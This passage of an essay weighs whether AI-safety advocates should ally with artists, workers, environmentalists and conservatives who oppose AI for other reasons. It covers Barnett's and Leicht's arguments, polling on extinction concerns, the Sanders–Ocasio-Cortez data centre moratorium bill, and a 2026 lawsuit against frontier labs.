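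A deeper disagreement was over what to compare a proposal with. Barnett wrote as though safety advocates could turn down a poor rule and wait for a good one. A commenter called Dzoldzaya replied that advocates would be lucky to have any say, and would have to compromise with groups that had other aims. Dzoldzaya argued that they should therefore support any proposal that is better than nothing, after accounting for the risk of getting stuck with it. Barnett would support such a proposal only if it were the only chance to regulate AI.

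Minh Nguyen, who had organised climate protests, pointed out that campaigns against AI would grow whether or not safety advocates joined them. If nobody advised the campaigners early, they would get bad policies passed. Nguyen suggested taking a decent proposal for governing AI to the protesters, explaining how it would solve their problem, and asking who agreed. If half said no, safety advocates could work with the other half.

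This is the best reply because it answers Barnett's main objection. The safety advocates would design the rule, and the protesters would support it. For example, a law could require developers to report their large training runs and the data they used. Artists would learn whether their work was included, and regulators would learn who was training what. The weakness is that artists need only the data requirement, so they could give up the other one in a negotiation.

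John Maxwell thought that passing one regulation would make others easier to pass, since the coalition would already exist. Barnett accepted this for similar rules but not for a change of direction. He argued that if a government hired officials who cared only about employment, replacing them later would be harder than hiring people worried about extinction at the start. Maxwell answered that safety advocates who took part might get some of those jobs, or win over some of the neo-luddites. Neither had evidence about how often this happens.

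Barnett did accept two other dangers that Maxwell raised, and said he wished he had included them. Maxwell feared that restrictions on data would push researchers towards methods that need less of it, making AI research harder to control, and would favour open-source developers over companies that can be held legally accountable. Chris Leong worried that copyright rules would slow responsible projects in the West while less responsible ones continued elsewhere. To avoid driving development into secrecy, Maxwell proposed that companies pay a fee to any artist in their training data who signs up for it. This would make AI somewhat less profitable without forbidding anything, though it would delay development only a little.

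### The five-year exception

Barnett made an exception if very powerful AI was less than five years away. Then there might be little to do except join "vaguely friendly groups" and help them pass poorly designed rules. He called this desperate but sensible. With more time, he expected better chances to regulate AI explicitly because of the risk of extinction, which he thought people would naturally care about.

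Five years from Barnett's post is late December 2027. He didn't say what would count as very powerful, so it may never be clear whether the condition was met. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (2026) quoted a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could surpass "almost all humans at almost everything" shortly after 2027. The same article, from April, noted that AI still failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. It also described an earlier view, supported by work from METR, which measures what AI models can do, that models can go from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding within a few years. The article said new research at MIT had overturned that view. Models have improved a good deal since April. If Amodei is right, Barnett's deadline will have been wrong by a few months or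 perhaps a year or two, which is too little to matter to the argument.

The reason for the exception matters more than the date. Barnett thought waiting was acceptable because better opportunities would come, and the first came quickly, with the 2023 open letter that Grace signed. But anyone who expects very powerful AI by 2031 is now within a five-year window, and by Barnett's reasoning should be more willing to accept imperfect rules than in 2022.

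Those rules would also have to take effect in time. The copyright disputes have gone on for years and the central one is unresolved, so someone who expects dangerous AI within two years gains little from starting another. The exception works best for measures that a government can impose quickly.

Barnett no longer wants a slowdown. In 2023 he contributed the essay "The possibility of an indefinite AI pause" to an online debate, where *AI pause will likely backfire* recommended it to readers. He later argued in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, had been easy to align, and that this was significant though not conclusive evidence about more capable systems. He also argued that judging an action is usually easier than producing it, so people should be able to tell when a slightly smarter AI is behaving badly and train it accordingly. He has since co-founded Mechanize,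 a company that aims to speed up the automation of work, and has said he disagrees with most effective altruists about whether to slow AI down.

The 2022 post's argument was meant for people who want delay, so this change doesn't refute it. But the change does affect what he would say about the artists. Someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy would object to the artists' rules mainly because those rules might slow AI down.

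### Can such an alliance be honest?

Barnett thought that advancing the artists' policies to buy time for alignment was "possibly" mildly dishonest, and that campaigning openly about extinction was more transparent. He mentioned this only briefly, but Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, developed the point in a later review of Grace's essay.

Habryka ranked the essay among the most important posts of 2022 and guessed that it had been very influential. Around the time it appeared, he and many others changed their strategies, and slowing AI down became a much more common goal. He admitted its influence was hard to measure. ChatGPT had come out three weeks before it appeared and might have changed many of the same minds without the essay.

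He agreed with most of Grace's arguments but was unhappy with how people had acted on them. He wrote that technological progress has been the main force behind humanity's success, so anyone who wants to stop a technology needs an unusually strong reason. Extinction could be such a reason, but the arguments that were winning support concerned jobs, copyright, disinformation and damage to traditional romantic relationships. He thought that anyone who accepted those arguments should also oppose a huge amount of other technology.

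This seems right about jobs, at least for the usual form of the argument, which would also have counted against the power loom and the spreadsheet. It is less convincing about copyright. Joseph Lemien, replying to Barnett, distinguished between making a profession obsolete, as spreadsheets and cars did, and using someone's work without consent. He objected only to the second, and that objection applies to very few other technologies. Barnett had said earlier in the exchange that he knew of no moral theory under which people owe money to those they merely learn from, unless they have agreed to pay. A safety advocate could honestly hold either view, but it would be dishonest to argue for Lemien's in public while privately agreeing with Barnett.

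Habryka thought that allying with such groups was probably still a good idea. He felt the temptation himself, because joining people who cared about these other harms and not much about extinction would make progress easy. But he worried that it is hard to ally with people without confusing their beliefs with one's own. He was unsure how far anyone could slow AI without giving up too much of the community's ability to think clearly, and he feared it was already too late for a sane discussion of that tradeoff.

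An honest alliance would therefore require its members to volunteer their real reasons as well as avoid lying. A safety advocate who supports a labelling law should say that extinction is the reason, even when an argument about disinformation would appeal more to the audience. The advocate can also use the disinformation argument, but only if they believe it and would still make it if it supported faster AI. The allies also need to know where the support ends. Artists might reasonably feel cheated if their partners lost interest as soon as a bill stopped slowing AI, or turned out to think that AI art was wonderful. By this standard, Sterri and Skjelbred's plan to secretly speed up automation and then lead the workers who lose their jobs is plainly dishonest.

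Keeping the agreement narrow would help. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* argues that safety advocates should engage in whatever politics their central aims require and no more, because each extra cause reduces their credibility with people who don't already agree. Under that advice, an advocate could support one clause of a copyright bill but should not become a campaigner for artists' rights.

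None of this fully deals with Habryka's worry, because people who absorb their allies' beliefs don't notice themselves becoming dishonest. After a year of campaigning beside people who fear disinformation, an advocate may sincerely think the evidence of its danger is stronger than it is. One safeguard is for advocates to write down their opinion of each of the allies' arguments beforehand, and to ask themselves for a specific reason whenever an opinion changes. Another is to keep talking to people who think the alliance is a mistake.

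## Does a broad coalition keep extinction risk on its agenda?

By 2026, people who feared extinction were campaigning with people who disliked AI for other reasons, which provided some evidence of how such partnerships work. In April of that year, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reported on two opposing views of these partnerships.

Alex McCoy builds support on the left for Humans First, a political advocacy group. He argued that the safety movement will never match the industry's money and influence unless it joins forces with constituencies that have power of their own. Rich men in San Francisco talking about extinction won't bring hundreds of people to a protest, he said, but jobs, surveillance, children and data centres will. He called these issues symptoms of a disease, which is that a few unaccountable investors and executives are gathering enormous power. He also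 argued that Congress will pass something about AI in any case, and that the groups that turn up will shape it.

John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, worries mainly about extinction but thinks campaigners must take "side roads" to reach that issue. In Transformer's example of an Ohio family, the father is uneasy about AI at his office, a data centre is being built behind the school, and a daughter wants to leave college for a construction job. Sherman wants safety advocates to actively take up all of these worries.

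McCoy's tactics are more persuasive than his diagnosis. A reader of Transformer objected that losing control of an AI means it acts against whoever oversees it. A publicly owned laboratory could build such a system too. A coalition could therefore break up the AI companies, or tax them heavily, and still leave much of the danger.

### Leicht's case against a movement

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, expects a broad movement to drop extinction risk from its agenda. In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025, he argued that most public support for regulating AI comes from worries about jobs, inequality, the environment and technology companies. In his view, anyone building a mass movement would have to recruit people through those worries, and would then struggle to keep them focused on safety.

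One reason is that movements hold together around fixed demands, while the best safety policy keeps changing. If campaigners had organised around a pause at the level of GPT-4, their demand would be unworkable today. Leicht compared this with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united many kinds of Eurosceptic behind one policy but could not easily move them on to another. Another reason is that nobody can see the risk of extinction fall. Road safety campaigners can count deaths, so they can explain to members why they are moving on from seat belts to speed limits. AI safety advocates have no such number, so Leicht expects members to drift towards causes with clearer victories.

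The Brexit comparison supports his argument less than it seems to. Nigel Farage later rebuilt a large following around immigration and the claim that elites had betrayed Brexit, so a movement can continue beyond its first demand. But Farage chose a new demand that his supporters already cared about, whereas safety advocates would need their supporters to follow technical advice.

Leicht also thought a movement would waste two advantages the safety field had. One was public support that politicians believed was spontaneous. If donors paid to organise it, opponents could dismiss all of it as manufactured. The other was the credibility of the field's experts, which would suffer whenever a protester did something extreme. He accepted that radical groups can help moderate ones, but only if people see the two as clearly separate, and he thought shared funding would make that impossible.

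Humans First is an early test of the worry about funding and origins. The New York Times' *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (2026) reported that the group grew out of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation. The chair of Humans First, Amy Kremer, is a former leader of the conservative Tea Party movement who said that social media and the lack of regulation had drawn her in. The group's origins became public, as Leicht had predicted, but there is no sign yet that politicians take its members less seriously as a result.

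Two embarrassments over extremism involved men who were worried about extinction, so the safety field would not have avoided them by keeping away from angry workers and farmers. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the wording. In April 2026, police arrested a man over a petrol bomb attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The man had written about existential risk and had reportedly posted 34 messages in an online forum run by PauseAI, a campaign group that condemned the attack.

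Leicht is open to working with other groups, but he wants separate organisations for young people, workers or artists, each campaigning on its own concern and none recognisable as part of a safety movement. His example is Encode, which presents itself as a voice for young people and has made progress with legislation on child sexual abuse material. He and McCoy therefore agree that safety advocates need other people's political strength, but they disagree about whether everyone should campaign as a single coalition.

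### What the polls can settle

People rank extinction low among their reasons to act on AI. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) drew on a survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe. According to Transformer, existential risk came last among their concerns in every demographic group. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper by people at Seismic, tested messages on 1,063 respondents. Messages about jobs and children mobilised them most, and those about existential risk mobilised them least.

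A British experiment had a similar result. Researchers asked 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act on each. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that extinction scored 14 out of 100, the lowest of all. The same essay compares PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town that gathered over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because signing a petition is much easier than travelling to a protest and the townspeople were opposing a single building. The experiment is better evidence because everyone did the same task.

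Most Americans polled still doubt that AI is safe. Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) reports a September 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults, which asked whether AI could be used dangerously in the next few years, "for instance by developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users". Of those polled, 63% said yes and 17% said no. Because the question combined nuclear weapons with blackmail, we can't tell which of them people had in mind. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), based on responses from more than 10,000 Americans, found that two thirds did not trust AI to be safe. Asked to explain in their own words, they mostly mentioned inaccurate information, misuse by bad actors and too little control or regulation.

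The ranking may have shifted since these surveys. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) interpreted statements by Senators Bernie Sanders, on the left, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, as a sign that politicians could now talk about extinction without harming their careers.

Both sides can use the polls. If extinction moves so few people, McCoy and Sherman are right that it can't draw enough people for a movement by itself. But people who join over other issues will have little reason to defend a clause about extinction when someone offers to trade it away, as Leicht fears. The surveys measured only what gets people to act, so to decide between the two views, a pollster would have to ask people who had joined over jobs whether they would accept a law that protected jobs and left frontier research unrestricted.

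### Coalitions that needed only a signature or a vote

The broadest success so far was blocking a proposal to stop American states from regulating AI, which 99 senators voted to strike out in 2025. The opposition ranged from musicians in Nashville to people who feared extinction and made their case on the podcast of Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. They only had to oppose the same proposal, so they had no text to negotiate. Leicht observed in *Seductive Salience* that the partners agreed on little of substance once the question became what Congress should do instead. He thinks public anger works well for blocking policies but poorly for designing them.

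In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a Statement on Superintelligence. Its signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Bannon, Prince Harry, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. They called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. The statement's introduction lists concerns including economic obsolescence, lost freedoms, national security and, last, extinction.

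Extinction stayed in the statement, and the proposed ban would also reduce the risk, since it covers development as well as products on sale. It helped that people worried about extinction wrote the statement and others only had to sign it. Signing was also easy, because nobody had to give up a clause that mattered to them or say how a government would enforce the ban.

### The data centre moratorium

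The campaign to halt data centre construction is a harder test, because it has produced a bill that offers something to each partner. The campaign began for reasons other than fear of extinction. Portuondo (2026), in *Moratorium gains traction*, reported that hundreds of advocacy groups, led by the environmental organisation Food and Water Watch, wrote to Congress in 2025 to demand a national moratorium. At first, only Sanders appeared to take up the idea. Local opposition was also spreading. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) described teenagers and parents crowding into a zoning meeting in Georgia, and conservative farmers blocking a data centre in Michigan.

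In February 2026, Sanders met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Sanders had proposed a moratorium some months earlier, so the idea did not come from them, but they may have influenced his reasons for it. In *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, a statement from his office on 23 February, he mentioned AI escaping human control after land, water, electricity and jobs. A month later, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), also from his office, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez listed the safety of humanity first. Ocasio-Cortez spoke of surveillance by immigration officers, sexual deepfakes and electricity bills, and more vaguely of "existential harm" to society.

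The text of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* is less focused on extinction than the announcement was.

| Part of the bill | What it covers | Where extinction appears |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | Warnings about lost jobs, surveillance and electricity use; past calls for a pause | Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity; the demand from the Statement on Superintelligence |
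| Conditions for ending the moratorium | Approval of AI products before release; jobs and shared wealth; electricity bills, climate, local consent, no subsidies, union labour | "The future of humanity", after working families, privacy and civil rights |
| Quarterly reports on each data centre | Finances, water, energy, emissions, noise, cooling chemicals, wages and similar matters | Nowhere |
| Export controls on chips | Countries without comparable laws | Only by reference to the conditions above |

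The bill's findings have no legal force of their own. Of the provisions that do, the product review comes closest to addressing extinction, but it applies when a company seeks to release a product, so a company could train a dangerous system and use it only in its own laboratory without asking for approval. The reports to the government would cover the chemicals used to cool a data centre but not the models trained there. In the discussion of *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, one commenter pointed to Sanders's summary of the bill, which describes the export controls as depending on laws against "existential risks". The bill's export clause does not contain that phrase.

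Still, the moratorium would restrict computing power, whatever its supporters' reasons. It would stop companies from building new data centres or upgrading existing ones, and the export controls would make it harder to move the work abroad. Environmental groups and farmers have now asked for a limit like this, though Carl Shulman doubted in 2022 that people with other grievances would ever do so.

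Supporters with other motives might agree to lift the moratorium in exchange for concessions that don't reduce extinction risk. Representative André Carson supports the House version. In *Carson Introduces Data Center Moratorium Bill* (2026), from his office, he complained about household costs and noted that data centres could create good union jobs. A company could satisfy him on both points and keep building larger models. Local opponents might settle for less. In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, an August 2026 interview with Leicht, the host suggested paying every household in a town $20,000 a year for ten years. Leicht agreed that companies could probably buy off purely local resistance, though he doubted it would work against state or national opposition.

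That bargaining has not happened yet. The Associated Press' *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber, so its supporters have not had to choose which clauses to save. Leicht thinks safety advocates got little from it in any case. In *Seductive Salience*, he argued that Sanders's wing of the party would have turned against AI anyway, because the issue fits its long fight with corporations. The people from Berkeley got involved early and influenced the language, but in his view they did not improve the policy. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* reasonably answers that some people who fear extinction would welcome the delay even if the bill lacks much of what they want.

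The connection could also harm the safety cause. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* argues that the moratorium ties AI safety to weak environmental arguments and left-wing populism, and could make more important rules harder to pass. Some potential allies would prefer to leave extinction out. Schneier on Security's *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* (2026) urges organisers to campaign against corporate wealth and power and to avoid "hyperbolic discussion of AI superintelligence". This is a direct attempt to set the coalition's agenda, and the polls suggest many members would go along with it.

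### November 2026: a lawsuit and an accusation

On 12 November 2026, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. The nonprofits want a court to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

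In the lawsuit, a group best known for consumer protection is asking for what people afraid of extinction want. It also has a practical reason to keep raising the danger, because the companies' warnings are part of its evidence. By contrast, someone could delete "the future of humanity" from Sanders's bill without changing the clauses about electricity and union labour. The plaintiffs could still settle the lawsuit for something narrower, such as a promise about advertising or consumer products.

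Six days later, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". The charge was that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web, in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, named the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark among the signers. The signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #86* counted more than 1,000 signers by 24 November.

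An accelerationist can sign the statement because Anthropic seems hypocritical or because its warnings encourage regulation, while a safety researcher can sign because the race might kill everyone. They would want opposite things from Anthropic next, so they can't base a joint policy on their agreement. They may still embarrass the company by signing, which is all they needed to do for this statement.

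### Would the allies stay?

Trust matters most with partners whose other aims are furthest from those of the safety community. Some safety advocates want to work with nationalist conservatives, whose complaints about AI include mass unemployment, addictive and sexualised chatbots, bias against conservative opinions, and the ambition to transcend human nature, which they see as an affront to God. Supporters of such an alliance say that wanting to stop AGI is enough, whatever the reason, and point out that conservatives have far more power in Washington than campaigners against algorithmic bias. One Transformer reader argued that a purely left-wing movement could never influence a right-wing administration.

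Sceptics answer that most of these complaints are about the use of AI, not its development. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's politics may be content with one that shares their own. Sceptics also doubt that people loyal to a political leader would keep opposing AI if the leader changed course. One sceptic put more trust in religious leaders, who might hold to a principle of human dignity regardless of who was in office.

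Most people worried about extinction want more than a domestic ban. They usually want China to stop too, but a nationalist who wants the United States to leave the United Nations may not support joint limits on computing power. Leicht made a similar point in a comment on *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*. He expects a broad coalition to find a pause in one country very attractive, because it would satisfy ordinary dislike of AI and be much easier to get. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* predicts that national security officials would resist such a pause, and that the president would veto it or negotiate an international one. Leicht replied that this requires a movement strong enough to force a pause through Congress, yet weak enough for officials to delay it while they negotiate. He is right that this is a narrow target, though a president who feared being overtaken by China would have good reason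 to aim for it.

A shared demand is most likely to last if allies have no easier way to get what they want. A farmer who fears for his well no longer needs a moratorium once the data centre moves to another county. Leicht warned in the ChinaTalk interview that people worried about jobs could likewise accept a halt to deployment while companies went on building better models internally. Neither change would satisfy someone who believes that making a superhuman mind is wrong in itself. The New Republic's *What Bernie and AOC Get Wrong About Data Centers* argues that rural conservatives' opposition is durable because it rests on the belief that those who bear the burdens should have the strongest say. That belief could keep them campaigning for years, but they would also have to accept a data centre that a town had freely chosen.

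How long the allies need to cooperate also matters. The senators who protected state AI laws had to agree for only one vote, so a shared demand was enough, and nobody had to trust Bannon afterward. A pause would have to survive elections, lobbying and perhaps a recession, so it needs either allies whose reasons will last or a law that is hard to repeal even after they leave.

PauseAI's American branch tries to handle this by ignoring recruits' motives. Its organising director, Felix de Simone, said in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that it welcomes anyone who accepts its proposed solutions. That requirement keeps out people who want different solutions, but it can't show what members would give up later. In 2022, Minh Nguyen had suggested taking a good proposal to the protesters and working with whoever agreed, but by late 2025 he was more pessimistic. He told Transformer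 that passionate people with a bad understanding of the situation would overwhelm such an alliance, and gave the dispute over data centres' water use as an example.

Safety advocates could find out more by making a specific request, such as asking the unions and environmental groups behind Sanders's bill to support a clause extending its review to models that companies use only internally. Those groups would give up almost nothing by supporting the clause, so a refusal would be a bad sign. If they agreed, the real test would be whether they still supported it when Congress offered them lower electricity bills and union jobs in return for dropping it.
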